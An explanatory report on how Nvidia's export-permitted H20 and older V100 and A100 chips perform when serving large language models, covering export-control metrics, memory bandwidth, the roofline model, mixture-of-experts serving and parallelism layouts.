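# How well export-permitted and older AI chips run frontier models

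## Which chips are these, and what do they give up?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the chips used to build and run advanced artificial intelligence. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of those chips, responded by designing weaker versions for Chinese customers. The best known, the H20, does arithmetic at about a seventh of the speed of the H100 it derives from, but reads its memory somewhat faster. Some operators also still run older chips, chiefly Nvidia's V100 from 2017 and A100 from 2020. How well all these chips run the largest AI models matters to their owners, and also to policy, because export rules based mainly on arithmetic speed may leave the capacity to run those models widely available.

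A large language model produces text using a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a developer adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text until the model predicts that text well. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. The model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Inference has two phases. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, and during decode, it writes its answer one token at a time.

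Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. An accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally designed for drawing images. GPUs account for roughly 80% of accelerator revenue, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, holds the model's weights and a record of the conversation so far. Its capacity limits how much of a model one chip can hold. Its bandwidth, the number of bytes the processor can read from it each second, usually limits decode speed.

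The largest models do not fit on one accelerator. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights that take up 350 GB in a 16-bit format, more than any chip discussed here can hold. Operators therefore split such a model across several accelerators, typically the eight in one server, or node. The speed of the links between chips, which Nvidia calls NVLink on its own hardware, then matters too.

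The companies behind the leading closed models do not disclose how big those models are, so public measurements on weak hardware come from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The largest open-weight models are probably about as big as the leading closed ones, though nobody outside the companies can confirm it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights, and Patel and Singh list an unconfirmed estimate of about 1.8 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4.

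### Number formats and total processing performance

A chip's arithmetic speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. The common formats are FP16, FP8 and FP4, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Shorter formats are faster but typically cause more calculation errors, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20, calculates in formats down to FP8. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, goes down to FP4.

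A chip without FP4 arithmetic can still get part of the benefit by storing the weights in FP4 and calculating in FP8. The weights then take half the space and half the time to read. *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), from the research organisation LMSYS, describes this method on H20s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. At FP8, the H20's TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368 and the H100's is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H20 gets the same score at FP16, where it runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long (148 × 16 = 2,368).

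The B300 has a TPP of 36,000 in FP8 but 54,000 in FP4, because it runs three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8 instead of the expected two. The B200, an earlier Blackwell chip, runs twice as fast in FP4 and scores 36,000 in both formats. IFP considers TPP misleading for comparing Hopper and Blackwell chips, because the measure treats speeds in different formats as directly comparable, while many workloads cannot use the FP4 speed in full. The formula also has no term for memory, which matters a good deal for inference.

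Nvidia's page for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion FP8 operations per second, twice the figure used above, because it assumes sparsity, meaning that two of every four weights are zero and the chip skips them. On ordinary, "dense" matrices the rate is 1,979 trillion, the figure in *Chip Specifications*, a table by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The H20 figures in circulation are dense ones, so dividing the H20's 296 trillion by 3,958 trillion puts it at 7.5% of an H100, half its true share.

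### Chips cut down for export

Nvidia's first versions for China, the A800 and H800, kept nearly all the speed of the A100 and H100. According to Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20*, Nvidia mainly slowed the links between chips, which hampers the very large clusters that training requires. By late 2023, Chinese companies were clearly training models on H800s without significant trouble. The Biden administration then limited total processing performance (TPP) regardless of link speed, along with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. An H800 has the same TPP as an H100, so slowing its links no longer kept it within the limits.

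Nvidia designed the H20 in response to those limits. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, written when the chip was about to enter mass production, described it as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

Nvidia made the H20 by disabling or throttling much of the GH100, the same piece of silicon used in the H100. Nvidia never published the number of active cores, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports 78 core blocks, based on an entry in a public benchmark database, against 132 in the fullest H100. That is 41% fewer blocks, but matrix speed is 85% lower. If the count is right, each active block does matrix arithmetic at only about a quarter of the H100's rate, so most of the cut lies inside the blocks. This is consistent with Tom's Hardware's figures for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,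 which AI models use much less. That speed drops by only a third, from 67 to 44 trillion operations per second.

The H20 has better memory than the H100, with 96 GB instead of 80 and 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth instead of 3.35. Both figures are about six-fifths of the H100's. IFP notes that the H100 has five stacks of HBM and the H200 has six, so the H20 looks like a Hopper chip with a sixth stack of the older memory used in the H100, though this is an inference from the numbers.

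A second version of the H20 has 141 GB of memory. In August 2026, LMSYS used both versions together, with the 96 GB chips for prefill and the 141 GB chips for decode, where the record of each active conversation has to stay in memory. LMSYS puts the B300's bandwidth at 1.67 times that of the larger H20, which implies 4.8 TB/s for the H20. The 141 GB H20 therefore matches the H200, the successor to the H100 with more memory, in capacity and bandwidth, but has about 15% of its arithmetic speed.

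Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export rules, but it has not always been permitted for export. The US government stopped sales to China in April 2025 and later offered licences, and Chinese regulators then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Chips already delivered kept working. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Together with SGLang* that Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, was running H20 clusters "at very large scale", and LMSYS still called the chip widely deployed almost a year later.

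### Chips that are merely old

The V100 and A100 were once Nvidia's leading data-centre chips, and they were not designed around export rules. Nvidia (2017) advertised the V100 at 120 trillion operations per second, and Nvidia (2019) raised this to 125 trillion for the model with the fastest links. The user guide of a German university cluster still had a page on the V100 in July 2026 (Tübingen ML Cloud, *V100*, 2026). IFP lists the V100 as exportable without a licence.

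The A100 is an older chip that, unlike the export-permitted ones, is still restricted. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the October 2022 rules as a ban on exporting to China any AI chip equal to or better than the A100. That includes the A100 itself, so a seller still needs a licence to ship one there. A Chinese company that already has A100s could not freely buy more today.

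### The figures side by side

All computing speeds in the table are dense rates. Link speeds are totals for both directions, as Nvidia reports them. A dash marks a chip that cannot calculate in FP8.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | FP16 speed (trillion operations/s) | FP8 speed (trillion operations/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16 or 32 | 0.9 | 125 | – | 300 | 2,000 |
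| A100 | 40 or 80 | 1.6 or 2.0 | 312 | – | 600 | 4,992 |
| H800 | 80 | 3.35 | 989 | 1,979 | 400 | 15,832 |
| H20 (96 GB) | 96 | 4.0 | 148 | 296 | 900 | 2,368 |
| H20 (141 GB) | 141 | about 4.8 | 148 | 296 | 900 | 2,368 |
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 989 | 1,979 | 900 | 15,832 |
| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 989 | 1,979 | 900 | 15,832 |
| B300 | 268 | 8.0 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 1,800 | 36,000 (FP8) or 54,000 (FP4) |

The H20 rows have the least official sources. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer, 12150073, could find no datasheet, and the reply suggested asking the sales team. The 96 GB row and the H800 row follow a table published by Zhang and colleagues at Ant Group, which runs the chips itself. For the 141 GB version, LMSYS puts the B300's FP4 speed at 45.6 times the H20's FP8 speed, which implies the same FP8 figure of 296.

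Some sources give figures that differ from these. Tom's Hardware lists the H100 at 495 trillion operations per second at FP16, which is half the dense rate and makes the H20 look only 3.3 times slower in that format. The correct factor is 6.7 at both FP16 and FP8. Tom's Hardware also lists the H800's links at 450 GB/s, while Zhang and colleagues give 400. IFP credits a server of eight A100s with 5 petaFLOP/s (5,000 trillion operations per second), which is double the dense rate and appears to count sparsity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* reports 288 GB of memory and 15 petaFLOPS for the B300, while SemiAnalysis lists 268 GB of usable memory and 13.5 petaFLOPS for the version used in eight-chip servers.

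The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, 20% more memory and about 20% more memory bandwidth. Its links to other chips are as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. When the new chips for China were unveiled, SemiAnalysis claimed that one of them would run language models over 20% faster than the H100. This was a projection, since the chip was not yet in mass production, and the projected gain is close to the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth.

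The chips rank differently by TPP than by memory bandwidth, which governs decode speed. The H20's TPP is only 18% higher than that of the V100, a chip from 2017, and less than half the A100's. Its bandwidth is more than four times the V100's, at least twice the A100's, and higher than the H100's. BIS regulates TPP, and it controls the A100 more strictly than it originally controlled the H20, although the H20 reads memory twice as fast.

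Compared with current hardware, the H20 again gives up more arithmetic than bandwidth, and by a wider margin. According to LMSYS, the B300 has 45.6 times the peak arithmetic of the 141 GB H20, in the number formats each would actually use, but only 1.67 times its bandwidth. The H200 has 6.7 times the arithmetic of that H20 version but no more bandwidth. The Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would approve H200 sales to China.

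Arithmetic speed usually limits both training and prefill, the stage when a model processes its prompt, so the H20's reduced arithmetic makes it a poor chip for training and slow on long prompts. Zhang and colleagues also list half as much network capacity for the H20 as for the H800 (four 400-gigabit adapters instead of eight), which slows traffic between servers when a model spans more than one.

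The older chips fall short of the H100 in more ways. An 80 GB A100 matches the H100's memory capacity but has 60% of its memory bandwidth, about a third of its FP16 speed, and no FP8 arithmetic. A V100 has at most 32 GB of memory, little more than a quarter of the H100's memory bandwidth, and links a third as fast. An operator running a very large model on V100s needs many more chips just to hold the weights, and then has to move data among them over the slowest connections in the table.

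## Why can a chip with little arithmetic still write text quickly?

The H20 does arithmetic at about a seventh of the H100's speed, yet under the right conditions it writes text slightly faster. Writing one token at a time takes very little arithmetic for each byte the chip fetches from memory. The processor spends most of its time waiting for data, so a much slower processor reduces writing speed only a little.

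### Prefill and decode, step by step

A language model is a stack of layers (61 in DeepSeek's V3 family), each with its own grids of weights. The model represents every token as a long list of numbers, and each layer multiplies that list by its weights. One part of the layer, called attention, lets the model use information from earlier tokens when it processes a token. To do this, the chip computes two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values, and saves them in memory as the KV cache.

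In prefill, the whole prompt is already known. The chip fetches the first layer's weights, multiplies them by the numbers for all the prompt's tokens together, and moves on to the next layer. With a 2,000-token prompt, it uses each weight 2,000 times per fetch. After the last layer, it has filled the KV cache for the prompt and has the first token of the answer.

During decode, the chip has to send each new token through all the model's layers by itself, because each token of the answer is part of the input for the next one. Every pass needs all the weights, and the small memories on the processor cannot hold tens or hundreds of gigabytes. The chip therefore reads the weights from HBM each time, uses each one for a single multiplication and addition, and discards it. It also rereads the KV cache, since the new token has to draw on everything before it. *BOOST* (Saxena, Ju and colleagues,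 2026) puts the weights of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from 2025, at 670 GB and the cache at about 1 GB for each user with 32,000 tokens of conversation.

Operators avoid much of the wasted reading by serving many users in the same step. The chip reads the weights once and uses them for one new token per user, so a batch of 30 does 30 times as much arithmetic per read of the weights. Batching doesn't reduce each user's KV cache reads, because every user has a separate cache. For this reason Patel and Singh describe attention during decode as limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

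### The roofline model

Engineers use a simple formula, the roofline model, to work out whether memory or arithmetic limits a given piece of work:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Arithmetic intensity, or operations per byte, is the number of multiplications and additions a task requires for each byte fetched from memory. On a graph, attainable speed rises in a straight line with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The corner, called the ridge point, equals peak arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth. In FP8, the H20's ridge point is 296 ÷ 4.0 = 74 operations per byte, and the H100's is 1,979 ÷ 3.35, or about 590.

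When work needs fewer than 74 operations per byte, memory speed limits both chips, and the H20 is 19% faster because its memory is faster. At 88 operations per byte, the two chips are equally fast. The H20 is then at its arithmetic limit, while the H100 still has most of its capacity idle and keeps speeding up until 590. Above 590, both chips are at their arithmetic limits, and the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

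It follows that the share of a chip's arithmetic in use and the share of its bandwidth in use are not independent. Each share is the amount of work done, divided by the time taken and the chip's peak rate. The time cancels when one is divided by the other, which leaves

arithmetic utilisation ÷ bandwidth utilisation = operations per byte ÷ ridge point

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), a paper from the Chinese insurance group Taikang on planning model deployments, gives the identity in this form. Its example is a DeepSeek-style model on 16 H20s, writing answers for 64 users at once, which takes about 11 operations per byte. If the chips use 80% of their memory bandwidth, they use 12% of their arithmetic capacity. H100s doing the same work would use 1.5%. Low arithmetic utilisation during decode is therefore a property of the work, and better software cannot raise it much unless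 it changes how many bytes the chip has to read.

A comparison of the H100 and H200 supports this account. The two chips contain the same processor die, as IFP notes, and differ only in memory, where the H200 has 43% more bandwidth and 76% more capacity. If arithmetic limited their speed, they would write text equally fast. On a 70-billion-weight model, SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* reports 79% more tokens per second from each H200 when every user gets 38 tokens a second, and 115% more at 58 tokens a second. Both gains are well above the difference in bandwidth, so the extra capacity must matter too, presumably by making room for more conversations at once.

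Saxena and colleagues ran a smaller but cleaner test, in which arithmetic speed stayed the same throughout. They used a machine whose GPU can also read the attached central processor's memory, at about a tenth of the speed of its own HBM. Reading from both memories at once cut the time per token by 4.3% at the same batch size. The usual method of copying the extra data into HBM first, which uses some of HBM's bandwidth, increased it by 6%. The 4.3% gain is less than half of the 10% expected if bandwidth were the only limit, so bandwidth was the main limit in that test but not the only one.

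### A worked example with 70 billion weights

An ordinary "dense" model uses all its weights for every token. With 70 billion weights in FP8, the weights take up 70 GB, which fits on one H20 or one H100. Each new token takes about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight.

For a single user, an H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds (70 ÷ 4,000 seconds) to read the weights for each token and 0.47 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. An H100 takes 20.9 milliseconds for the reading and 0.07 for the arithmetic. A chip can calculate on some weights while it fetches others, so the longer of the two times limits its speed. The H20 can therefore write at most 57 tokens a second, using under 3% of its arithmetic capacity, and the H100 at most 48, using about 0.3%.

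Each additional user in a batch adds arithmetic but no weight reading. On the H20, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at a batch of 17.5 ÷ 0.47, or about 37 users. On the H100, this happens at about 295 users. These batch sizes are half the chips' ridge points because each one-byte weight requires two operations per user.

| Users in the batch | H20, all users (tokens/s) | H100, all users (tokens/s) | H100 relative to H20 |
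|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 910 | 770 | 0.84 |
| 37 | 2,110 | 1,770 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 2,110 | 3,060 | 1.4 |
| 128 | 2,110 | 6,130 | 2.9 |
| 295 | 2,110 | 14,100 | 6.7 |

The H100 matches the H20's speed per user at about 44 users, soon after the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit. Beyond that point, the H20's users share a fixed 2,110 tokens a second. Each gets 33 tokens a second with 64 users and 7 with 295, while each H100 user still gets 48.

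The crossover is the same in FP16, because reading the weights and doing the arithmetic both take twice as long. It comes at a smaller batch if the operator stores the weights in FP4 and calculates in FP8, as LMSYS does on its H20s. Reading then takes half as long and the arithmetic takes the same time, so an H20 could serve a lone user at up to 114 tokens a second, but arithmetic would become the limit at about 18 users. Compressing the weights this way speeds up small batches but doesn't raise the H20's maximum total throughput.

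### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is the KV cache. Patel and Singh calculate that a 70-billion-weight Llama-type model needs 1.3 GB of cache in FP16 for a 4,000-token conversation and 42.9 GB for a 128,000-token one. An H100 takes about 0.39 milliseconds to read the 1.3 GB and 0.07 milliseconds to do the weight arithmetic for the same user. Each added user therefore adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so with 4,000-token conversations the H100 never reaches its arithmetic limit, however large the batch.

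This shrinks the H100's advantage. Its total speed levels off at about 2,600 tokens a second, against the H20's 2,110, so it is about a fifth faster rather than 6.7 times as fast. The arithmetic of attention, which this estimate ignores, would widen the gap a little. The H100 could use all its arithmetic on this model only if conversations were shorter than about 700 tokens. The H20's crossover also moves, from 37 users to 100 or more, because it now has more to read too.

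A single chip would run out of memory before reaching that batch size. An H20 holding 70 GB of weights has room for about 20 conversations of 4,000 tokens, and an H100 with the same weights has room for about seven, so larger batches need several chips.

The datasheet rates are also optimistic. On an H20 cluster, Liu measured 89% of the advertised FP8 speed and, using an improvised test, 81% of the advertised memory bandwidth. At those rates the ceiling for a single user falls from 57 tokens a second to about 46, and the crossover rises only from 37 to 41. Splitting a model over several chips adds delays while they exchange results. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), a study of theoretical limits by Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia's research arm, calculates the time for a step as whichever takes longer, the reading or the arithmetic, plus these delays. Liu also cites measurements in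 which single-user decode on chips with fast memory reached only about 27% of the theoretical speed, because starting each small piece of work on the processor also takes time. The single-user figures are therefore the least reliable in the table.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The model in Liu's case has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers have 256 experts and use eight per token.

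With one user, the chips read only the experts that the token needs, so the ratio of arithmetic to reading is about the same as in a dense model. With many users, the tokens go to different experts, and the chips have to read every expert that any token needs. If tokens spread evenly, a batch of B users needs 1 − (1 − 8/256)^B of the experts in each layer, which is 3% for one user, 40% for 16 and 87% for 64. A large batch makes the chips read nearly all 671 GB of weights, while the arithmetic for each user's token uses only 37 billion weights.

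Reading the weights takes 671 ÷ 37, or about 18, times as long relative to arithmetic as it would if every token used every weight. The crossover moves up by the same factor, from 37 users to about 670 on H20s and from 295 to more than 5,000 on H100s. A weak processor is therefore much less of a handicap with such a model, provided that the chip has enough memory bandwidth.

Attention offsets part of this gain. When Liu includes the arithmetic for 8,000 tokens of conversation per user, the H20 crossover, where arithmetic starts to take longer than reading memory, falls from 670 users to about 225. It falls only to about 450 if the model uses sparse attention, a method in DeepSeek's later models that reads only selected parts of the cache. Liu concludes that the H20 can't reach its arithmetic limit because the 16 chips run out of memory first, at about 70 users. That is true when all the chips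 share the work of every layer and each keeps a full copy of the cache. Liu's alternative layout gives each chip its own users and has room for 644 in total. Scaling up Liu's figures for 64 users suggests that arithmetic would overtake reading in this layout at around 390 users, although traffic between the chips would by then take longer than either.

All of these times are calculated minimums. Liu had measured the cluster's components but had not yet compared the whole calculation with a running model.

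At a batch of 32, Davies and colleagues calculate 42 operations per byte for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, and 90 for DeepSeek-V3. They take both figures as evidence that memory limits decode, which is right for the chip they model, whose ridge point is about 560. The H20's ridge point is 74, so its arithmetic would limit decode for DeepSeek-V3 at that batch size.

Liu counted 11 operations per byte for a nearly identical model serving twice as many users. Part of the difference comes from the layout, because having 16 chips read 16 copies of the same cache adds bytes but no arithmetic. Much of the rest probably comes from the length of the conversations. DeepSeek's models compress the KV cache with multi-head latent attention, which leaves few bytes to read but many operations to perform on each. In Liu's example, attention already accounts for 9.4 of the 14.2 trillion operations in a step,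 and its share grows as the conversation gets longer.

Somala argued in *Ban the H20*, a March 2025 essay calling for tighter controls, that this compression makes short and medium conversations depend more on arithmetic, which favours the newest chips, while long ones stay limited by memory. On Liu's figures, however, long conversations should push an H20 towards its arithmetic limit, unless the layout has many chips reading the same bytes. Each byte of compressed cache leads to about 250 operations, more than three times what an H20 can perform in the time it takes to read a byte. An H100 can perform 590 operations for each byte it reads, so it would still be limited by memory.

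### Is the H20 really 20% faster than the H100?

The best-known claim about the H20 is SemiAnalysis' 2023 projection that it would beat the H100 by over 20%. Longport's *Compared to the H100, how does the performance of NVIDIA's AI chips*, a translated press article, traces the estimate to a performance model, apparently that of SemiAnalysis' Dylan Patel. In that model, the H20's peak token rate was 20% higher than the H100's at moderate batch sizes, and its wait between tokens was 25% shorter at low ones. Longport attributes this to a Llama model of 70 billion weights in an 8-bit format running well on a single H20 but needing two H100s.

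Memory bandwidth accounts for most of the 20% lead. In the worked example, the H20 leads by 19% at every batch size up to 37 and loses its lead at about 44, a range that can fairly be called "moderate". But the time between tokens for a single user is 16% shorter rather than 25%, so Patel's model must have included something besides bandwidth.

Memory capacity could account for the rest, at least for total output. Suppose a pair of H20s and a pair of H100s each run the 70-billion-weight model and fill their remaining memory with 4,000-token conversations. The H20s can hold about 93 conversations and the H100s about 69. Both pairs take about 24 milliseconds to read everything they hold, so the H20s write about a third more tokens in the same time, though their arithmetic is only just fast enough. An advantage of over 20% is plausible then. Longport's comparison of one H20 with two H100s is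 less convincing, because 70 GB of weights fit on a single H100, though with little space left over. Two H100s also have more combined memory bandwidth than one H20, so they should respond faster to each user, even if they cost more.

Few published tests compare the two chips directly. *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips*, an undated summary by Architects' Tech Alliance on a Chinese technology account, describes a test of single chips running Llama 2 13B in FP16 with a batch of 16. Averaged over three combinations of prompt and answer length, the H20 ran at 1.1 times the speed of the H100 and 1.8 times that of the A100. It was slower than both in prefill and faster than both in decode. This is weak evidence because the summary doesn't give the lengths or the software, but the pattern is expected. The batch was well below 37, and the gain over the H100 was about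 half what bandwidth alone would allow because the runs included prefill.

The claim then lost its conditions as it spread. Somala kept some of them, limiting the 20% speedup to "particular inference workloads" and the shorter wait to low batch sizes. In April 2025 IFP's *The H20 Problem*, which urged the US government to stop H20 shipments, stated without conditions that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Its only source for the number was the SemiAnalysis projection. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that an H20 is probably 10 to 20% faster than an H100 in the decode phase with small or moderate batches, and by more where its extra memory lets it serve more people.

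An H20 can't match an H100 at prefill, whatever the batch size. When a dense model reads a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the chip uses every weight 8,000 times per fetch, as it would when writing for a batch of 8,000 users. That is far above both chips' ridge points, so the H100's full arithmetic advantage applies. At peak speed, an H20 would need 3.8 seconds to read such a prompt into the 70-billion-weight model, and an H100 would need 0.6 seconds. For the DeepSeek-style model on 16 chips, with half of the peak arithmetic in use, Liu calculates at least 256 milliseconds on H20s and about 38 on H100s.

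Which chip finishes a whole request sooner depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. In the worked example, with a single user, the H20 takes about 0.4 milliseconds longer per prompt token and 3.4 milliseconds less per answer token, so it finishes sooner if the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer. Batching makes the comparison much less favourable to the H20, because users share the time saved in decode while each prompt still needs its own arithmetic. At a batch of 16, the H20 finishes sooner only when prompts are less than about half as long as the answers. A chatbot writing long chains of reasoning from short questions may meet that condition, but a system that summarises documents or works through a large body of code will not.

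Operators can avoid the trade-off by running the two phases on separate machines. Davies and colleagues report that DeepSeek assigns ten times as many servers to decode as to prefill, which suggests that most of its serving hardware runs the phase that suits the H20.

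## How many chips does it take to hold and run a trillion-parameter model?

Fast memory helps a weak chip only if the model fits in it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up about 1.6 TB in FP8. Storing them takes at least 20 H100s, 17 of the 96 GB H20s or 12 of the 141 GB version. A working service also needs room for every user's KV cache. With its weights mostly in FP4, the model runs on eight 141 GB H20s, but with room for only one conversation of a million tokens. Serving many people takes 16 or 32 chips, and the number they can serve depends heavily on how the operator divides the model among them.

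### Ways to divide a model

Dividing a model also makes it faster. Sixteen chips that each hold a sixteenth of the weights can read their shares at the same time, so reading all the weights takes a sixteenth as long. But the chips then have to exchange results over the links between them.

Tensor parallelism gives each chip a slice of every layer. Each chip multiplies the tokens' numbers by its slice, then the chips add up their partial results in an exchange called an all-reduce. Liu counts two all-reduces per layer, or 122 per step for a 61-layer model. Each one is small, about 1.7 MB for 64 users on Liu's figures, but the next calculation can't start until it finishes.

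The links inside a server carry this traffic faster than the network between servers does. *Decode Token Parallelism* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and Reddy, 2026) found that an all-reduce for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, took 6.5 times as long across 64 H100s in eight servers as across the eight chips in one server. The part of the layer that needed the all-reduce ran 55% slower on 64 chips, although each chip had an eighth as much arithmetic.

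Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive groups of layers to different chips or servers. They only need to send each token's intermediate values from one group of layers to the next, so a slow network matters much less. Each token still has to pass through every layer in turn, so a single user gets no faster service, but total output rises because each stage can work on a different group of users. Splitting users into smaller groups wastes some memory bandwidth, because the chips must read the weights again for each group. Shrestha and colleagues found that four groups of 32 users spent 3.17 times as long in the weight-heavy part of a layer as one group of 128, though overlapping the stages can offset some of that extra time.

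Expert parallelism, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts on different chips. Each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results come back. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's technical report, calculates that each GB/s of link speed can keep up with 6.1 trillion operations per second. By that rule an H20 needs about 48 GB/s and an H100 about 320 GB/s, because the H20 does arithmetic more slowly. Liu's H20 servers are connected to each other at only about 12.5 GB/s per chip. That is too little by this rule, although about half the traffic stays inside a server, and chips that are waiting for memory give the network more time than the rule assumes.

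Expert parallelism doesn't specify how to divide attention among chips, and that choice determines where the KV cache is stored. Attention consists of several parallel calculations called heads. In the usual form of tensor parallelism, each chip keeps the cache for its own heads, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management. DeepSeek's V3 family can't do this because all its heads share one compressed cache, so splitting the heads among chips requires a full copy on every chip. *UlaCache* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same duplication with another model on eight B300s, where only 12.5% of the cache slots held distinct data.

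The alternative is data-parallel attention, in which each chip computes all the attention for its own users and stores only their caches. This removes the duplicates, but every chip then needs a full copy of the attention weights. Operators of large mixture-of-experts models often combine data-parallel attention with expert parallelism.

### How many conversations fit

The number of conversations that fit in memory is

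conversations = (memory − weights − overhead) ÷ (tokens per conversation × KV bytes per token)

When all the chips store the same cache, the formula for a single chip gives the limit for the whole group. When each chip stores its own users' caches, the group's limit is the single-chip result multiplied by the number of chips.

Liu's 671-billion-weight model runs in FP8 on two servers, each with eight 96 GB H20s. Its KV cache takes 70 KB per token, or about 0.57 GB for a conversation of 8,192 tokens. Liu's totals imply that overhead takes about 14 GB per chip.

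With tensor parallelism, each chip holds 42 GB of weights, which leaves 96 − 42 − 14 = 40 GB for the cache. At 0.57 GB per conversation, that fits 70 conversations. The other 15 chips don't raise that number, because they hold copies of the same 70 caches.

With expert parallelism and data-parallel attention, each chip holds a sixteenth of the experts (41 GB) and its own copy of the other weights (18 GB). The remaining 23 GB holds 40 conversations that no other chip stores, so sixteen chips hold about 640 (Liu's exact figure is 644). Storing 17 GB more weights per chip raises the number of users ninefold.

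In the tensor-parallel layout, memory capacity limits the number of users long before arithmetic does. Each additional user takes 0.57 GB of the 40 GB available on each chip but adds only about 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic to a step that takes at least 20, so faster arithmetic would not help. Under the same formula and overhead, 16 H100s would hold only about 42 conversations with tensor parallelism and about 200 with data-parallel attention, because each has 16 GB less memory.

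Memory was also the limit when Shrestha and colleagues loaded Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 onto a server of eight H100s. The weights took 454 GiB (a GiB is 7% more than a GB), which left 106 GiB for the cache, enough for six users with 32,000 tokens each. Serving 128 such users would have needed 2,016 GiB. Arithmetic was not the obstacle, since the weight-heavy part of a layer took only 24% longer with 128 users than with one.

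### Step times on 16 H20s

Liu then calculates the shortest time each step could take when 64 users with 8,192 tokens each are waiting for their next token. Liu calls the method "Floor First" because it finds this minimum before anyone runs a benchmark. Times in the table are in milliseconds.

| Layout | Reading weights | Reading KV cache | Arithmetic | Network | Whole step | Users that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
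| Tensor parallelism | 10.5 | 9.2 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 19.7 to 31.6 | 70 |
| Tensor parallelism with sparse attention | 10.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 12.8 to 23.2 | 70 |
| Expert parallelism with data-parallel attention | 14.7 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 15.3 to 28.9 | 644 |

The lower figure for a step assumes that memory reading, arithmetic and network traffic overlap perfectly, so the step takes only as long as the slowest of the three. The higher figure assumes that they happen one after another. A real step can take even longer, because the higher figure leaves out software delays and time spent waiting for the slowest chip.

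These bounds are one author's calculations. Liu's July 2026 draft lists comparing them with a running model, at 12 or more settings, as future work. The memory and arithmetic times use datasheet speeds. With the speeds Liu measured for the cluster's parts, the bounds are 15 to 24% longer. Liu also assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts, but LMSYS found a marked imbalance when serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This imbalance makes other chips wait for the ones with popular experts.

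At 64 users, the ranges for the two main layouts overlap too much to tell which is faster. The main argument for expert parallelism is that it can serve more users. Scaling Liu's figures to 644 users gives a step of roughly 44 to 95 milliseconds, mostly because of network traffic. Total output would then be about 6,800 to 14,600 tokens a second, compared with 2,100 to 3,400 for tensor parallelism at its limit of 70 users. Nine times as many users would therefore bring only three to four times the output, and each user would get 10 to 23 tokens a second instead of 30 to 49.

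The order reverses for a single user, and tensor parallelism is faster. All 16 chips share the work, and reading the weights takes only 0.6 milliseconds because the token needs few of the experts. The 122 all-reduces take 4.0 milliseconds, at 33 microseconds each. The whole step takes at least 4.9 milliseconds, which allows up to 205 tokens a second. With data-parallel attention, one chip does all of the user's attention while the others sit idle. It reads about 19 GB, which takes almost 5 milliseconds, and the 116 exchanges between experts take another 7 milliseconds. This limits the speed to about 85 tokens a second.

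For a single user, moving data takes almost none of the all-reduce time. Liu measured about 33 microseconds both within a server and between servers, and attributes the delay to the software that starts each exchange. Better software could cut the delay to about 10 microseconds. Davies and colleagues conclude that such delays must be around one microsecond for a system to make full use of its memory bandwidth, far less than Liu measured.

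Tests in *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), a study of sparse attention, give some independent support for the reversal. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ran on eight chips, a single request was slower with data-parallel attention than with the other layout, because data-parallel attention left seven of the chips with no attention work.

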